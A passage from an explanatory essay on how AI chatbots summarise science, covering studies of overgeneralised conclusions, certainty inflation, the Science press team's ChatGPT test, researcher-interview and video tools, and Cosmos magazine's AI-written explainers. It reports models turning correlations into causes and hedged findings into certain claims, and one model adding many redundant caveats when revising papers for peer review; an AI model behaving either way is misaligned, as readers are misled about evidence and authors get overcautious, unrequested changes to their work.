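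The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the chatbot summaries as in the human ones, which people often misread as "five times as likely". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the human summaries contained a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 30 to 70. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about two to one, or 68% of the chatbot summaries, which is a little over twice as many. The pooled figure combines models that varied widely. By the study's estimates, GPT-4 Turbo had about twice the odds of the human writers, ChatGPT-4o 17 times and DeepSeek 29 times.

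Specialists writing for other specialists are a demanding standard of comparison. Most people get their science news from writers with more reason to make a finding sound exciting, such as university press officers. Sumner and colleagues found that 40% of the British press releases they could assess for advice gave stronger or more direct advice than the journal article. Among releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the article did, such as "causes" in place of "is linked to". Among releases about research on animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the article in applying the results to humans. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not.

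Bratton and colleagues studied a later sample and found rates of 51% for advice, 27% for causal claims and 21% for human relevance. The rate for human relevance probably fell because British universities agreed to be more open about their animal research. Some earlier press releases may have been vague about the species because the university didn't want to draw attention to its animal laboratories.

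Press officers may also respond to criticism. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) used a stricter definition of overstatement in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* and found it in 28% of relevant releases in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015. The original press release study was published between those two periods and was widely publicized. But the rate in 2011 was 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

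These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for chatbots, because the press release studies didn't count generics or changes of tense. Advice is the only kind of exaggeration that both lines of research measured. Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated advice in 85 of 462 releases, or 18%. With the plain prompt, the four older models introduced advice in only 1.5% to 3% of their summaries, and all four removed it slightly more often than they added it. This comparison is still rough, because Sumner and colleagues also counted hints of advice, and press releases are supposed to interest the public. On this evidence, though, the older models' main fault was dropping the limits on a finding rather than adding advice.

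### What is a summary for?

Whether a broader statement is a mistake may depend on the summary's purpose. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, and that scientists routinely generalise much further in their discussion sections. A summary has to explain a study to people who weren't involved in it, which takes some interpretation. Grawitch says that if every step beyond the abstract counts as an error, the test can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

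Some of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples support this. In one, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the reference to adults with obesity but wrote that the study concluded surgery "is associated" with less cancer. That change of tense seems unlikely to harm anyone.

A more worrying example comes from an abstract on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. It reported that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. That sentence omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and a parent could take it as a general assurance of safety. The coding treats both examples alike, so LLaMA's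 rate of 89% does not measure the share of its summaries that would mislead someone in a way that matters. To find that share, specialists would have to judge each broadened claim against the evidence.

Grawitch's view of abstracts is less convincing, because a summary can be faithful to an abstract and still overstate the research. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claims were weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. One model did all the rating, however, and all the journals came from one publisher, MDPI. In a sample used by Bratton and colleagues (2020), about 40% of journal articles based on correlational evidence already made causal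 claims. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use.

Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise full clinical articles as well as abstracts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the summaries of the full articles as in the articles themselves.

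The purpose of a text matters when judging advice that goes beyond a study. Bratton and colleagues point out that a press officer who adds a warning against eating too much chocolate to a story about its benefits would count as exaggerating if the journal article contained no such warning. But someone who asks a chatbot for a summary is asking what the study found. If the answer includes the model's extrapolation without marking it, the reader can't tell it apart from the findings.

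### How readers understand general statements

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, examined part of a question that the evidence above does not answer, which is whether broad wording changes what readers think. They took 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medicine papers and wrote each in three ways: as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Each participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each wording, and was randomly assigned to a version of the survey.

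The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They rated on five-point scales how widely a conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The team also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

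Across all groups, generics seemed to apply more widely than past-tense statements (by 0.36 points) and hedged ones (by 0.30). Past-tense statements scored slightly higher than generics on credibility and hedged statements slightly lower, so writers don't seem to lose credibility by reporting a study's findings in the past tense.

The groups also read the same generics differently. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points less. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The models differed from laypeople even more on credibility, with ChatGPT-5's ratings more than one point higher. A researcher may write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and assume that readers will infer the usual limits, but lay readers seem less likely to do so.

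When people were asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of those who chose a wording picked "this study suggests", and only 6% picked the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 runs and "this study suggests" in the other 24. This result could help explain why models put so many generics in their summaries, but the evidence is indirect because choosing a phrase in a survey is a different task from summarising a paper.

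The study provides less evidence about belief. A reader who rates "beetroot juice lowers blood pressure" as widely applicable may believe that the juice works for nearly everyone, or may only recognise that the sentence makes a broad claim, without believing it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their scale doesn't separate these two responses. They also didn't measure what people believed about statins beforehand, or whether anyone changed their mind. Participants saw single sentences without context and never read an AI-written summary.

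The laypeople were also unusual, since 93% of them had a bachelor's degree. Readers with less education might take generics more literally or distrust them more.

### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the full test on the leading models of late 2026. The rates in the table describe chatbots from 2024 and early 2025. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the 2025 paper itself as the text, and did not reliably see the same broadening. Grawitch calls this result anecdotal, and a test on one paper is weak evidence, especially when that paper is about overgeneralisation.

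*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of recent but mostly small models, found a related problem involving certainty rather than breadth. "Beetroot juice may lower blood pressure" and "beetroot juice lowers blood pressure" are equally broad, but the second sounds more certain. The researchers gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked them either to paraphrase each one or to rewrite it as if for *The New York Times*. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, then judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original.

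Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 44% to 75% of the news versions. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the level of certainty as to lower it. Claude 4.5 Haiku and a small Gemini 3.1 model had the highest rates when writing news, partly because they wrote in the style of science journalism, with verbs such as "discovered". LLaMA 3.3 70B, the worst model in the 2025 study, also had the highest average rate across these tasks and two medical ones.

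These figures include slight changes, about which people tend to disagree. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to judge a sample of the sentence pairs and found low agreement among them, though gpt-5.4-mini matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did. In the medical tasks, which used sentences from X-ray reports, repeated paraphrasing increased the overstatement. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters if a chatbot summarises a press release that another chatbot wrote from an AI summary.

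The newest evidence on a leading model shows that it can be too cautious when asked to anticipate criticism. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking them to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8% on the grounds that the evidence did not establish them. Two doctoral students checked its revisions against the full papers and found that most of the retractions were justified, but that most of the added caveats were redundant. The model did not add these extra caveats when the prompt asked only for polishing. It is still unknown whether the model is cautious enough when a member of the public asks for a simple summary.

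### Remedies

Peters and Chin-Yee proposed lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. A model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(score / temperature) / sum of e^(score / temperature) for all possible words

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 gives "lowered" a 60% probability and "lowers" 40% after "beetroot juice". At 0.7, the probability of "lowered" rises to 64%, and at 0.5 to 69%. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the program takes the most probable word every time. In the 2025 study, summaries written at zero had 76% lower odds of containing a generalised conclusion than those written at 0.7.

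Belem and colleagues, by contrast, found that always choosing the most probable word consistently increased changes in certainty, mostly upwards. Both results could be right, because a low temperature makes the model stick to its likeliest wording, which only helps if that wording is faithful to the source. If the model had given "lowers" a 60% probability, a temperature of zero would have produced the broader claim every time. Most people can't change the temperature in an ordinary chatbot.

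Peters and Chin-Yee also advised users against explicitly asking for accuracy. That advice may already be out of date, since in experiments by Liao and colleagues, GPT-6-astra added many more caveats when asked for a scientifically accurate revision than when asked to polish the text. Belem and colleagues found that suitable prompts reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them. The advice to use Claude or older models depended even more on which models were available in early 2025.

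Developers could also add a hidden instruction telling the model to report results in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee suggested this without testing it, and the later generics study casts some doubt on it. In that study, laypeople took past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference between generic and past-tense headlines in how widely readers thought the results applied, but adding "some" made the results seem to apply slightly less widely. For the beetroot trial, saying that 45 people over 60 drank the juice for six weeks would probably help more than changing "lowers" to "lowered".

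The last proposal was for developers to run the same comparison on every new model before releasing it. Coding thousands of summaries by hand is slow, but Belem and colleagues used an automated judge, which suggests that software could do much of the work as long as people check a sample of its decisions.

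## The journal Science tests ChatGPT, and later tools for researchers

Exaggerated press releases tend to be followed by exaggerated news, so a press office takes a serious risk if it uses an unreliable model to draft them. The press team of *Science* and its sister journals spent about a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, could write its briefs. Eisenstadt (2025) reported in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that the chatbot did not meet the team's standards.

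### What a press brief has to do

Every Sunday the team sends reporters a newsletter with about five briefs on new papers. Abigail Eisenstadt, the senior writer who led the test, described the format in an interview on the Grammar Girl podcast, *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. A brief is 250 to 350 words and opens with the most important point, followed by the background, the methods and a conclusion. The writers avoid words like "groundbreaking", because all research builds on earlier research, and they write "participants with" a disease to put the person before the illness.

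For the test, the writers nominated papers that they had already written briefs about. Some papers were just fun, but the writers also looked for difficulties such as heavy jargon, human participants or a controversial subject like Facebook's role in elections. This wasn't a random sample, then, and an average paper might have been easier. A colleague gave each paper to ChatGPT with three prompts:

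- a general summary in lay language
- a precise summary for a high school reader
- a brief that followed the team's own outline

The team had the idea in December 2023 and ran the test for 40 to 50 weeks. Eisenstadt estimates that it covered around 64 papers. The team barely changed the prompts during the test and never showed ChatGPT an example of a good brief. The writer of each original brief then judged ChatGPT's briefs on the same paper.

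### The scores

Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* gives the average ratings reported by the technology site Ars Technica. On a scale from 1 to 5, the summaries scored 2.26 for whether they could blend into the team's press package and 2.14 for whether they were compelling. Only one summary earned a 5 on either question, while the writers gave thirty 1s. Eisenstadt likewise told Grammar Girl that the averages all lay between two and three. Eisenstadt called that "not too bad", though it meant a lot of editing.

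The averages combine two kinds of judgement. According to temilib's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, which quotes the team's white paper, writers at first judged all three summaries of a paper together, but from April 2024 they scored each one separately. The white paper doesn't indicate whether the third prompt did better than the other two. That comparison would be useful because a press office using ChatGPT would presumably choose a prompt of that kind.

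The writers complained that ChatGPT confused correlation with causation and left out context. In one case, it didn't mention that soft actuators, the flexible parts that move some robots, tend to be very slow. It also kept calling results "groundbreaking" or "novel" until the prompt told it to stop. That instruction may have worked because it is much easier to follow than a general one to avoid inaccuracies, which backfired in the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee.

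A few summaries were much worse than the rest. One was so far off that the writer asked whether ChatGPT had received the right paper, and another started discussing bacteria in the brain.

### Transcribing and translating

Eisenstadt's main conclusion was that ChatGPT could transcribe a study but not translate it. Transcribing means restating what the paper reports in simpler words. Translating also requires explaining what the result means and how it fits with other research.

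For the invented beetroot trial, a transcription might read: "Adults over 60 who drank beetroot juice for six weeks had systolic pressure four points lower than those who didn't." A translation would add that blood pressure tablets usually produce a bigger drop, and that six weeks is too short to tell whether the juice prevents strokes. The paper might not mention either point, so the writer has to know them and realise that readers need them.

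ChatGPT did best on reviews and perspectives, in which a scientist interprets the work of a whole field. Eisenstadt said this was because a person had already done the translating, so ChatGPT only had to transcribe the result. When the team asked for one brief about two related papers, ChatGPT could focus on only one. At a 2024 conference, Matthew Wright, the team's deputy director, quoted Eisenstadt as saying, "It can summarize and it can't synthesize" (Roldan, *ScienceWriters2024 panel interrogates concerns, potential, and shortfalls of generative artificial intelligence*).

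Eisenstadt thinks the reason is that ChatGPT doesn't take part in society and so can't tell what matters to people. The test can't show whether that's right. The prompts may have been part of the problem. Two of the three only asked for a summary at a certain level, whereas a new human writer would have had old briefs to learn from.

### From a correlation to a cause

One of the papers, from *Science Advances*, looked at psychiatric disorders and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). In a November 2025 interview with The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt says the paper found a correlation between higher BMI in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia, but that correlation went away in adulthood. One of ChatGPT's headlines was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds."

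The headline's worst error was to present a correlation as a cause. It also equated higher BMI with obesity, although a child can be heavier than average without being obese, and it left out the adult result.

Suppose that growing up poor makes children more likely to be heavy and also more likely to develop schizophrenia later, while weight itself has no effect. In an invented group of 10,000 children, half of them poor, the numbers could look like this:

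| Invented figures | Heavier children | Later schizophrenia | Other children | Later schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (risk 1.2%) | 1,500 | 18 | 3,500 | 42 |
| Better off (risk 0.6%) | 500 | 3 | 4,500 | 27 |
| All | 2,000 | 21 (1.05%) | 8,000 | 69 (0.86%) |

Overall, the heavier children have a higher rate of schizophrenia, but only because more of them are poor. Among poor children, heavy and light children have exactly the same risk, and the same is true among better-off children. Helping a child lose weight would not prevent schizophrenia here, but a parent who read ChatGPT's headline might well blame themselves for their child's illness.

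Sumner and colleagues found that press officers make this mistake too, but Eisenstadt considered it a beginner's error and said ChatGPT made it several times.

### Why checking used up the time

The schizophrenia headline doesn't look wrong by itself. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that an editor would have to read the whole study, including the methods, to catch the mistake. A press writer has to do that reading anyway, so a model can save only drafting time. For a hypothetical brief that takes two hours of reading and one hour of drafting, it could save at most an hour. The writer would then need part of that hour to check each sentence against the paper and rewrite the weak ones. With drafts that scored just over 2 out of 5, this work may take the whole hour.

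A missed mistake does even more harm, because the newsletter is only useful if reporters trust it. Eisenstadt said that a broken relationship with a reporter takes a very long time to repair.

Speed alone is a poor measure of these tools. Columbia Journalism Review's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* found that chatbots summarised local government meetings in about a minute, while a person would take three to four hours. But the longer AI summaries included only about half of the facts.

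Drafting with AI saves time for some people, such as the medical writers timed by McMinn and colleagues. OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists who used a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and they reported working almost twice as fast. But about 45% of them said the time spent checking and correcting answers limited the tool's value, according to 许悦 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. These scientists chose to sign up for the plan, so they probably liked AI more than most. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), the study behind the survey, also examined the scientists' messages and found that they followed up on about a third of their requests, such as by asking for a check or a revision.

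### How far to trust the scores

The writers knew which texts came from ChatGPT, and Eisenstadt gave two reasons for this. The team was already busy, and only someone who knew the paper would notice that a summary had left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. The second is a good reason, because the lay readers in most blinded trials can't notice what is missing. But the team could have blinded expert judges too, by having two writers read the same paper and one score the other's brief alongside ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. This would also have shown what score a colleague's brief gets, and without that comparison it's hard to say how bad 2.26 is.

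The raters were also comparing ChatGPT's work with their own and judging a tool that might take over part of their job, which may have biased them. According to temilib, Ars Technica thought this bias might be significant, and the team acknowledges in the white paper that it couldn't account for human biases. Eisenstadt says that no jobs were at risk. Bias could easily have lowered the scores, but it can't explain ChatGPT's error in the schizophrenia headline, so specific errors are better evidence than the average scores.

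ChatGPT did much better in the blinded Cochrane trial by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues than in the *Science* test, but the Cochrane team had refined its prompt beforehand, whereas the *Science* team kept its prompts almost fixed. Researchers also wrote the Cochrane summaries, while the *Science* writers produce briefs professionally.

The white paper limits its findings to how well ChatGPT Plus followed the team's own style and standards, and a summary can be accurate and useful without fitting a house style. No reporters or members of the public rated the summaries, so the test provides no evidence about whether readers would understand or trust them.

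The models are now old as well. Eisenstadt believes they all belonged to the GPT-4 generation, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Some later systems are clearly better at combining papers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reported in February 2026 that experts preferred literature reviews from newer AI tools to those by human researchers in 51% or 70% of cases, depending on the tool, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The newer tools' reviews were written for specialists and were two to three times as long as the human ones, which probably helped. Still, it no longer seems safe to claim that AI in general can't synthesize research.

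In November 2025 the *Science* team had no plans to repeat the test. Eisenstadt mentioned the idea of having reporters compare human and AI briefs side by side, but doubted they would have the time.

### A model that interviews the researcher

Two tools from 2026 keep the researcher who wrote the paper involved. Researchers already know their own study, so they can spot a false claim about it without hours of reading.

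The AI interviewer built by Alshomary and colleagues only asks questions and leaves the researcher to write the summary. The team had no collection of real interviews about papers to train it on, so they had a DeepSeek model read the press release and the start of each paper and write an imaginary interview that matched the release. They then trained two small models, versions of Llama and Qwen, on the journalist's side of these interviews, about 80,000 questions and remarks.

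The trained models sounded like journalists but rarely followed up on an answer or asked why the research mattered to society. The team therefore trained them further on pairs of questions, with one question in each pair marked as better. The better question was the request for an explanation if the researcher's last answer was unclear or too technical, and otherwise the one about the research's effect on society.

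The team tested the trained models on 500 further papers, with another model playing the researcher. Of the fully trained Llama model's questions, 81% were requests for clarification and 23% were about society, compared with 63% and 15% for an ordinary Llama model with a simple prompt. (A question could count in both categories.) But 41% of the questions from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, were about society, with a detailed prompt and no special training. The DeepSeek model that wrote the imaginary interviews also judged the results, so the trained models may have done well partly because they had learned to produce the kind of question it rates as good.

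Only nine doctoral students took part in the test with real people, in which each of them tried both systems. When they wrote their summaries, they could copy text from their paper but not from the chat. Seven of the nine preferred the interviewer for learning to communicate, and six were happier with the summary they wrote after using it. If the students had chosen by tossing coins, seven or more would have picked the interviewer about 9% of the time:

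(36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 46 / 512 ≈ 0.09

The numbers on top are how many ways seven, eight or nine of the nine students could choose the interviewer. The probability of six or more is about 25%. The preference may be real, but nine people are too few to establish it. The alternative was also weak, an ordinary small Llama model that few students would choose in 2026.

In the chats with the ordinary model, six of the nine students mostly gave instructions, which left the work to the machine. With the interviewer system, all nine mostly answered questions, so they practised the explaining themselves. One student found this "less cognitively tiring" because they didn't have to think up prompts, and another said it made them think harder about their points. Two complained about redundant questions.

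The interviewer was weakest at helping students relate their paper to other research, which the *Science* writers had also found lacking in ChatGPT's briefs. The students gave it an average of 2.4 for this, compared with 3.7 for explaining the paper's impact on society. The ordinary model averaged 2.1 for related research. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that their models fall behind on scientific context.

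### Papers as 45-second videos

In *PaperTok*, a team at the University of Washington describes a tool of the same name that gives AI a much larger part. The team first interviewed eight science communicators, who said that a video has to win viewers over within seconds, and that artificial voices and sloppy visuals make it look as though nobody cared. The tool then works in steps:

1. The researcher uploads a paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out four findings and writes four possible opening lines, or hooks, of at most 15 words, each with a script.
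2. The researcher chooses a script, edits it if necessary and sets the tone of the synthetic voice.
3. Veo 2, Google's video model, makes a clip for each scene. The researcher can change the text and regenerate any clip.
4. The video ends with a picture of the paper's first page, the names of its authors and the name of the person who made the video.

To limit exaggeration, the instructions to Gemini require hooks to turn claims into questions, so "AI causes X" becomes "Could AI cause X?" But for the rest of the script, they give "This means..." as a more conversational version of "The findings suggest...". This wording is easier to listen to, but it invites exaggeration by removing the sentence's only hint of uncertainty.

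Eighteen researchers, mostly doctoral students, each made a video about one of their own papers in about 20 minutes. Sixteen used a script exactly as Gemini had written it. Accuracy was still the most common reason for choosing a script, and one researcher took a duller hook because the other scripts contained errors. Half felt that the tool had oversimplified their work, but they generally accepted this as a trade-off for a short video.

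The pictures caused more trouble. Most of the researchers got one or two clips with invented or irrelevant details, such as glittery butterflies in a video about classrooms. They could correct a wrong word in a script, but they could only replace a wrong picture by generating the clip again, which might not fix the problem. One researcher said they would be "ashamed to share" the video with their study's participants because nonsense text kept appearing in the clips.

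### What viewers thought of the videos

The team surveyed the 18 researchers and 100 other people recruited online. Everyone watched three AI-made videos about the same paper. One came from PaperTok, one from SciSpace, which narrates a summary over the paper's own figures, and one from PDFtoBrainrot, which reads out a slang version over video game footage. Viewers gave PaperTok an average of 3.91 out of 5 for being engaging, and the other two 2.94 and 2.92. They rated PaperTok and SciSpace about equally believable, accurate and trustworthy, and rated both above PDFtoBrainrot.

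These ratings measure perceived credibility. Viewers could not tell whether a video was accurate unless they knew the paper. The survey measured learning by asking people whether they agreed that they had learned something, and Chan and colleagues' work on personalised summaries showed that people can be bad judges of that. The study also included no human-made videos for comparison, so PaperTok's high scores show only that it beat two other AI tools.

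The survey then asked whether knowing that AI had made the videos affected people's opinion of them.

| Answer | 100 viewers | 18 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the content less | 36 | 12 |
| No effect | 55 | 6 |
| Trusted the content more | 5 | 0 |
| Had not known until then | 4 | 0 |

The researchers seem more suspicious than the viewers, but with only 18 researchers, the difference is not statistically significant. They agreed less with the statement "I trust the use of AI for science communication" (2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for viewers), and that difference was statistically significant. In their comments, viewers mostly judged whether a video was clear, engaging and well made, and minded the AI mainly when they noticed mistakes.

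The 36% figure is only a rough guide to how much trust a video loses when people learn that AI made it. People had to judge what had influenced their own opinions, which is hard. The question also covered all three videos together, so some of the lost trust may be due to the slang and video game footage. A randomised experiment in which only half of the viewers were told about the AI would give a better estimate.

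All 18 researchers liked the closing credits, and several viewers said credits made a video more credible. The idea is that people will make sure a video is correct if their name is on it. But some researchers were uneasy about the words "created by", because AI had produced the script, pictures and sound. One felt "more like an approver", and another deleted their own name from the credits and left only PaperTok's.

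## Cosmos magazine's AI-written explainers

In July 2024, the Australian popular science magazine Cosmos published six short AI-written explainers on its website, on topics such as black holes, carbon sinks and what happens to the body after death. These were for the general public, whereas ChatGPT's briefs in the *Science* press team's test never reached a reporter. Cosmos disclosed that AI had generated the explainers, but by mid-August it had paused the project after complaints from science journalists, former editors and its own contributors.

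### A grant and a change of owner

The project began under a different owner, the Royal Institution of Australia, an Adelaide charity that had published Cosmos since 2018. The charity won a grant from the 2023 round of a news fund paid for by Meta, the owner of Facebook, and run by the Walkley Foundation, a journalism body. In February 2024, five full-time editorial staff took voluntary redundancy, according to AdelaideAZ's *Cosmos magazine to continue as Adelaide-based science quarterly after governments funds rescue*. By April the charity was warning that the June issue could be the last, as Karakulak (2024) reported in *CSIRO acquires Cosmos, RiAus education unit*.

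On 14 June CSIRO Publishing, the editorially independent publishing arm of Australia's national science agency, took on the magazine for a year. It inherited the AI project, which was due to run from March 2024 to February 2025. The explainers came out in July. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) exposed the project on 8 August, and on 12 August CSIRO (2024) announced that Cosmos had "briefly paused" it. The CSIRO Staff Association, a union, pointed out that the Australian government had released its National Science Statement the same day, with a warning that generative AI posed "new risks to trust in institutions".

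### How the system worked

Cosmos used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first looks up documents relevant to a question and then gives them to a language model to write from. Cosmos' *AI use in the media* describes three steps:

1. The system searched an archive of more than 16,000 Cosmos stories, by staff and freelancers, for ones relevant to the topic.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 helped to write a draft.
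3. Trained science communicators checked the facts and edited the draft. At least two people had to review each explainer before publication.

Cosmos didn't explain how its search worked. Many RAG systems turn every text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The program then compares the question's vector with each story's:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

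Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, while |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose each text's vector has only two numbers. The question "What happens to our bodies after death?" has the vector (0.9, 0.1), a story about forensic science has (0.8, 0.3) and a story about black holes has (0.1, 0.9). The forensic story scores 0.97 and the black hole story 0.22, so GPT-4 receives the forensic story. Real systems use hundreds of numbers or more per text.

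A high score means a story is on topic, but not that it is correct or up to date. GPT-4 can also garble the stories it receives, or add information from its training. Cosmos claimed only that RAG reduces the risk of invented facts, which is fair.

The archive may have been a poor source for this explainer, though. Science magazines mostly report new findings, while an explainer about death needs textbook facts that a journalist may never have had reason to write down. If no archived story gave the timing of rigor mortis, GPT-4 would have had to supply it from its training. The published explainer names no sources, so readers can't tell which facts came from the archive.

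### The errors

Jackson Ryan, president of the Science Journalists Association of Australia, told the news agency AFP that the article about death described scientific processes incorrectly or oversimplified them. AFP's report, published in the newspaper Dawn, gives two examples.

The Cosmos explainer said that rigor mortis, the stiffening of the muscles after death, sets in "as soon as 3 to 4 hours after death". Ryan said research shows the timing is less definite. Newsweek's *This is what happens to your body when you die* gives a similar figure of two to four hours, but as the usual onset. The explainer's "as soon as" presents a typical time as the minimum, while Chemistry World's *The morbid yet elegant chemistry of decomposition* puts the earliest onset at about 30 minutes. A reader who relied on the explainer would wrongly conclude that a body can't be stiff an hour after death.

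The other was autolysis, in which a cell's own enzymes destroy it. The explainer called this "self-breaking", which Ryan said was a poor description. The term is clumsy but close to the meaning of the Greek roots, and the next sentence mentions enzymes and self-digestion.

The published text also contains a slip that a non-expert could spot: the stiff phase "typically lasts for until 36 hours". This could mean that the stiffness lasts 36 hours or that it ends 36 hours after death. According to Newsweek, it passes between 36 and 72 hours after death.

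None of this would hurt anyone, and both of AFP's examples come from one of the six articles, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They are still embarrassing for Cosmos, which promised in the article's label that a trained science communicator had checked the facts.

### Why the checks failed

Neither Cosmos nor CSIRO seems to have explained publicly how the errors got through. A checker who looked up rigor mortis would have found figures close to three or four hours and probably moved on, because the mistake was in the words around the number.

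Explainers are also harder to check than summaries. The *Science* writers could compare each brief with one paper, but the explainer about death makes dozens of claims in roughly 350 words, and no single document contains them all. Chemistry World has published a labelled AI summary at the top of an article about decomposition and forensic science, and the editor who checked it only had to compare it with the article.

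It's also unclear what the Cosmos checkers compared the drafts with. Malone writes in *Why AI is a force for good in science communication*, a Physics World article, that Cosmos had checked the text against its archive. Cosmos describes the archive as the source of the drafts. If the checkers used it too, they could have confirmed that a claim had appeared in Cosmos before, but not that it was true.

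The phrase "lasts for until" looks like a half-finished human edit, because GPT-4 rarely makes that kind of grammatical mistake. Perhaps someone changed "up to" to "until" and forgot to delete "for". That would mean a person edited the article, but nobody checked the sentence afterwards.

Cosmos could have learned from the American technology site CNET, which began publishing AI-written explainers about personal finance in November 2022. Editors reviewed those too. One explainer gave the first-year earnings on $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest as $10,300 instead of $300. After the site Futurism drew attention to the articles in January 2023, CNET paused the project, reviewed all 77 and corrected 41, although many of the corrections were minor. Cosmos added an archive search to this method but still relied on editors to find mistakes in fluent, confident text.

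### Contributors' consent

Some of the 16,000 stories came from freelancers, and contributors complained that nobody had told them about the project or consulted them. Cosmos replied that it did not use the archive to train GPT-4 or any other model, and that its journalists had long used old stories as research for new ones.

The point about training is relevant because training on a story can affect everything a model later writes, while retrieval only gives the model the story for one task. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a freelancer may be happy for a colleague to consult an old article and still object to a machine using it to produce articles that the magazine might otherwise have paid a freelancer to write. Whether Cosmos legally needed permission depends on what rights each contributor had sold. Ryan also objected that AI systems like GPT-4 are trained on copyrighted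 material, which the magazine's reply doesn't address.

In *Data is the new uranium*, Mark Pesce lists an essay about losing a regular column in Cosmos under the title "AI stole my job and my work, and my boss didn't know or care". Pesce isn't hostile to AI in general, and had argued a few months earlier that it was lazy to devalue work because AI had helped make it.

### Staff and money

Two former editors also objected. Gail MacCallum, who described herself as a "huge proponent of exploring AI", said that having it create articles was "past my comfort zone". Ian Connellan had not known about the project and would have called it a "bad idea".

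This was made worse by the fact that five of the magazine's eight staff had left in February. The charity that ran Cosmos had applied for the grant before they left, when it was already short of money, so the order of events doesn't show that AI replaced them. Saving money was still a motive for using AI. Will Berryman, who ran the charity, told the ABC that such tools could help publishers produce content more cheaply as advertising revenue fell, and that "the business model is broken for things like Cosmos". Cosmos also said that AI would free its journalists to report news and interview researchers, and both reasons can be true.

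Critics also disliked the use of a journalism grant for technology that might put journalists out of work. That complaint is weaker than it sounds, because Meta's fund had separate parts for public interest journalism and digital innovation. GXpress' *Last Meta fund projects ‘set to make difference’* (2024) lists the Royal Institution of Australia under the second part, which offered up to $250,000 for projects that supported "economic sustainability", a description that fits an AI writing tool well.

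Public money kept the magazine running, although the grant did not come from taxpayers either. CSIRO (2024) said that the agency and the federal and South Australian governments contributed to the takeover, and AdelaideAZ puts the state's share at $500,000. South Australia's deputy premier, Susan Close, called this "an investment against misinformation", so taxpayers had some reason to expect the magazine to get its facts right.

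### The case for the experiment

Cosmos defended the explainers as part of an experiment. It wanted to give other newsrooms evidence about the risks and benefits of AI, and it argued that nobody could judge the technology without trying it. It also admitted that it should have explained the project before publishing anything.

This defence is weak because publishing six articles isn't much of an experiment. The only measurement Cosmos described was a planned comparison of how long people took to check and edit an AI draft with how long a journalist took to write and check an explainer from scratch. That would have been useful, and the *Science* test had no such figures. But Cosmos didn't say it would count errors in both kinds of explainer or ask readers what they had understood.

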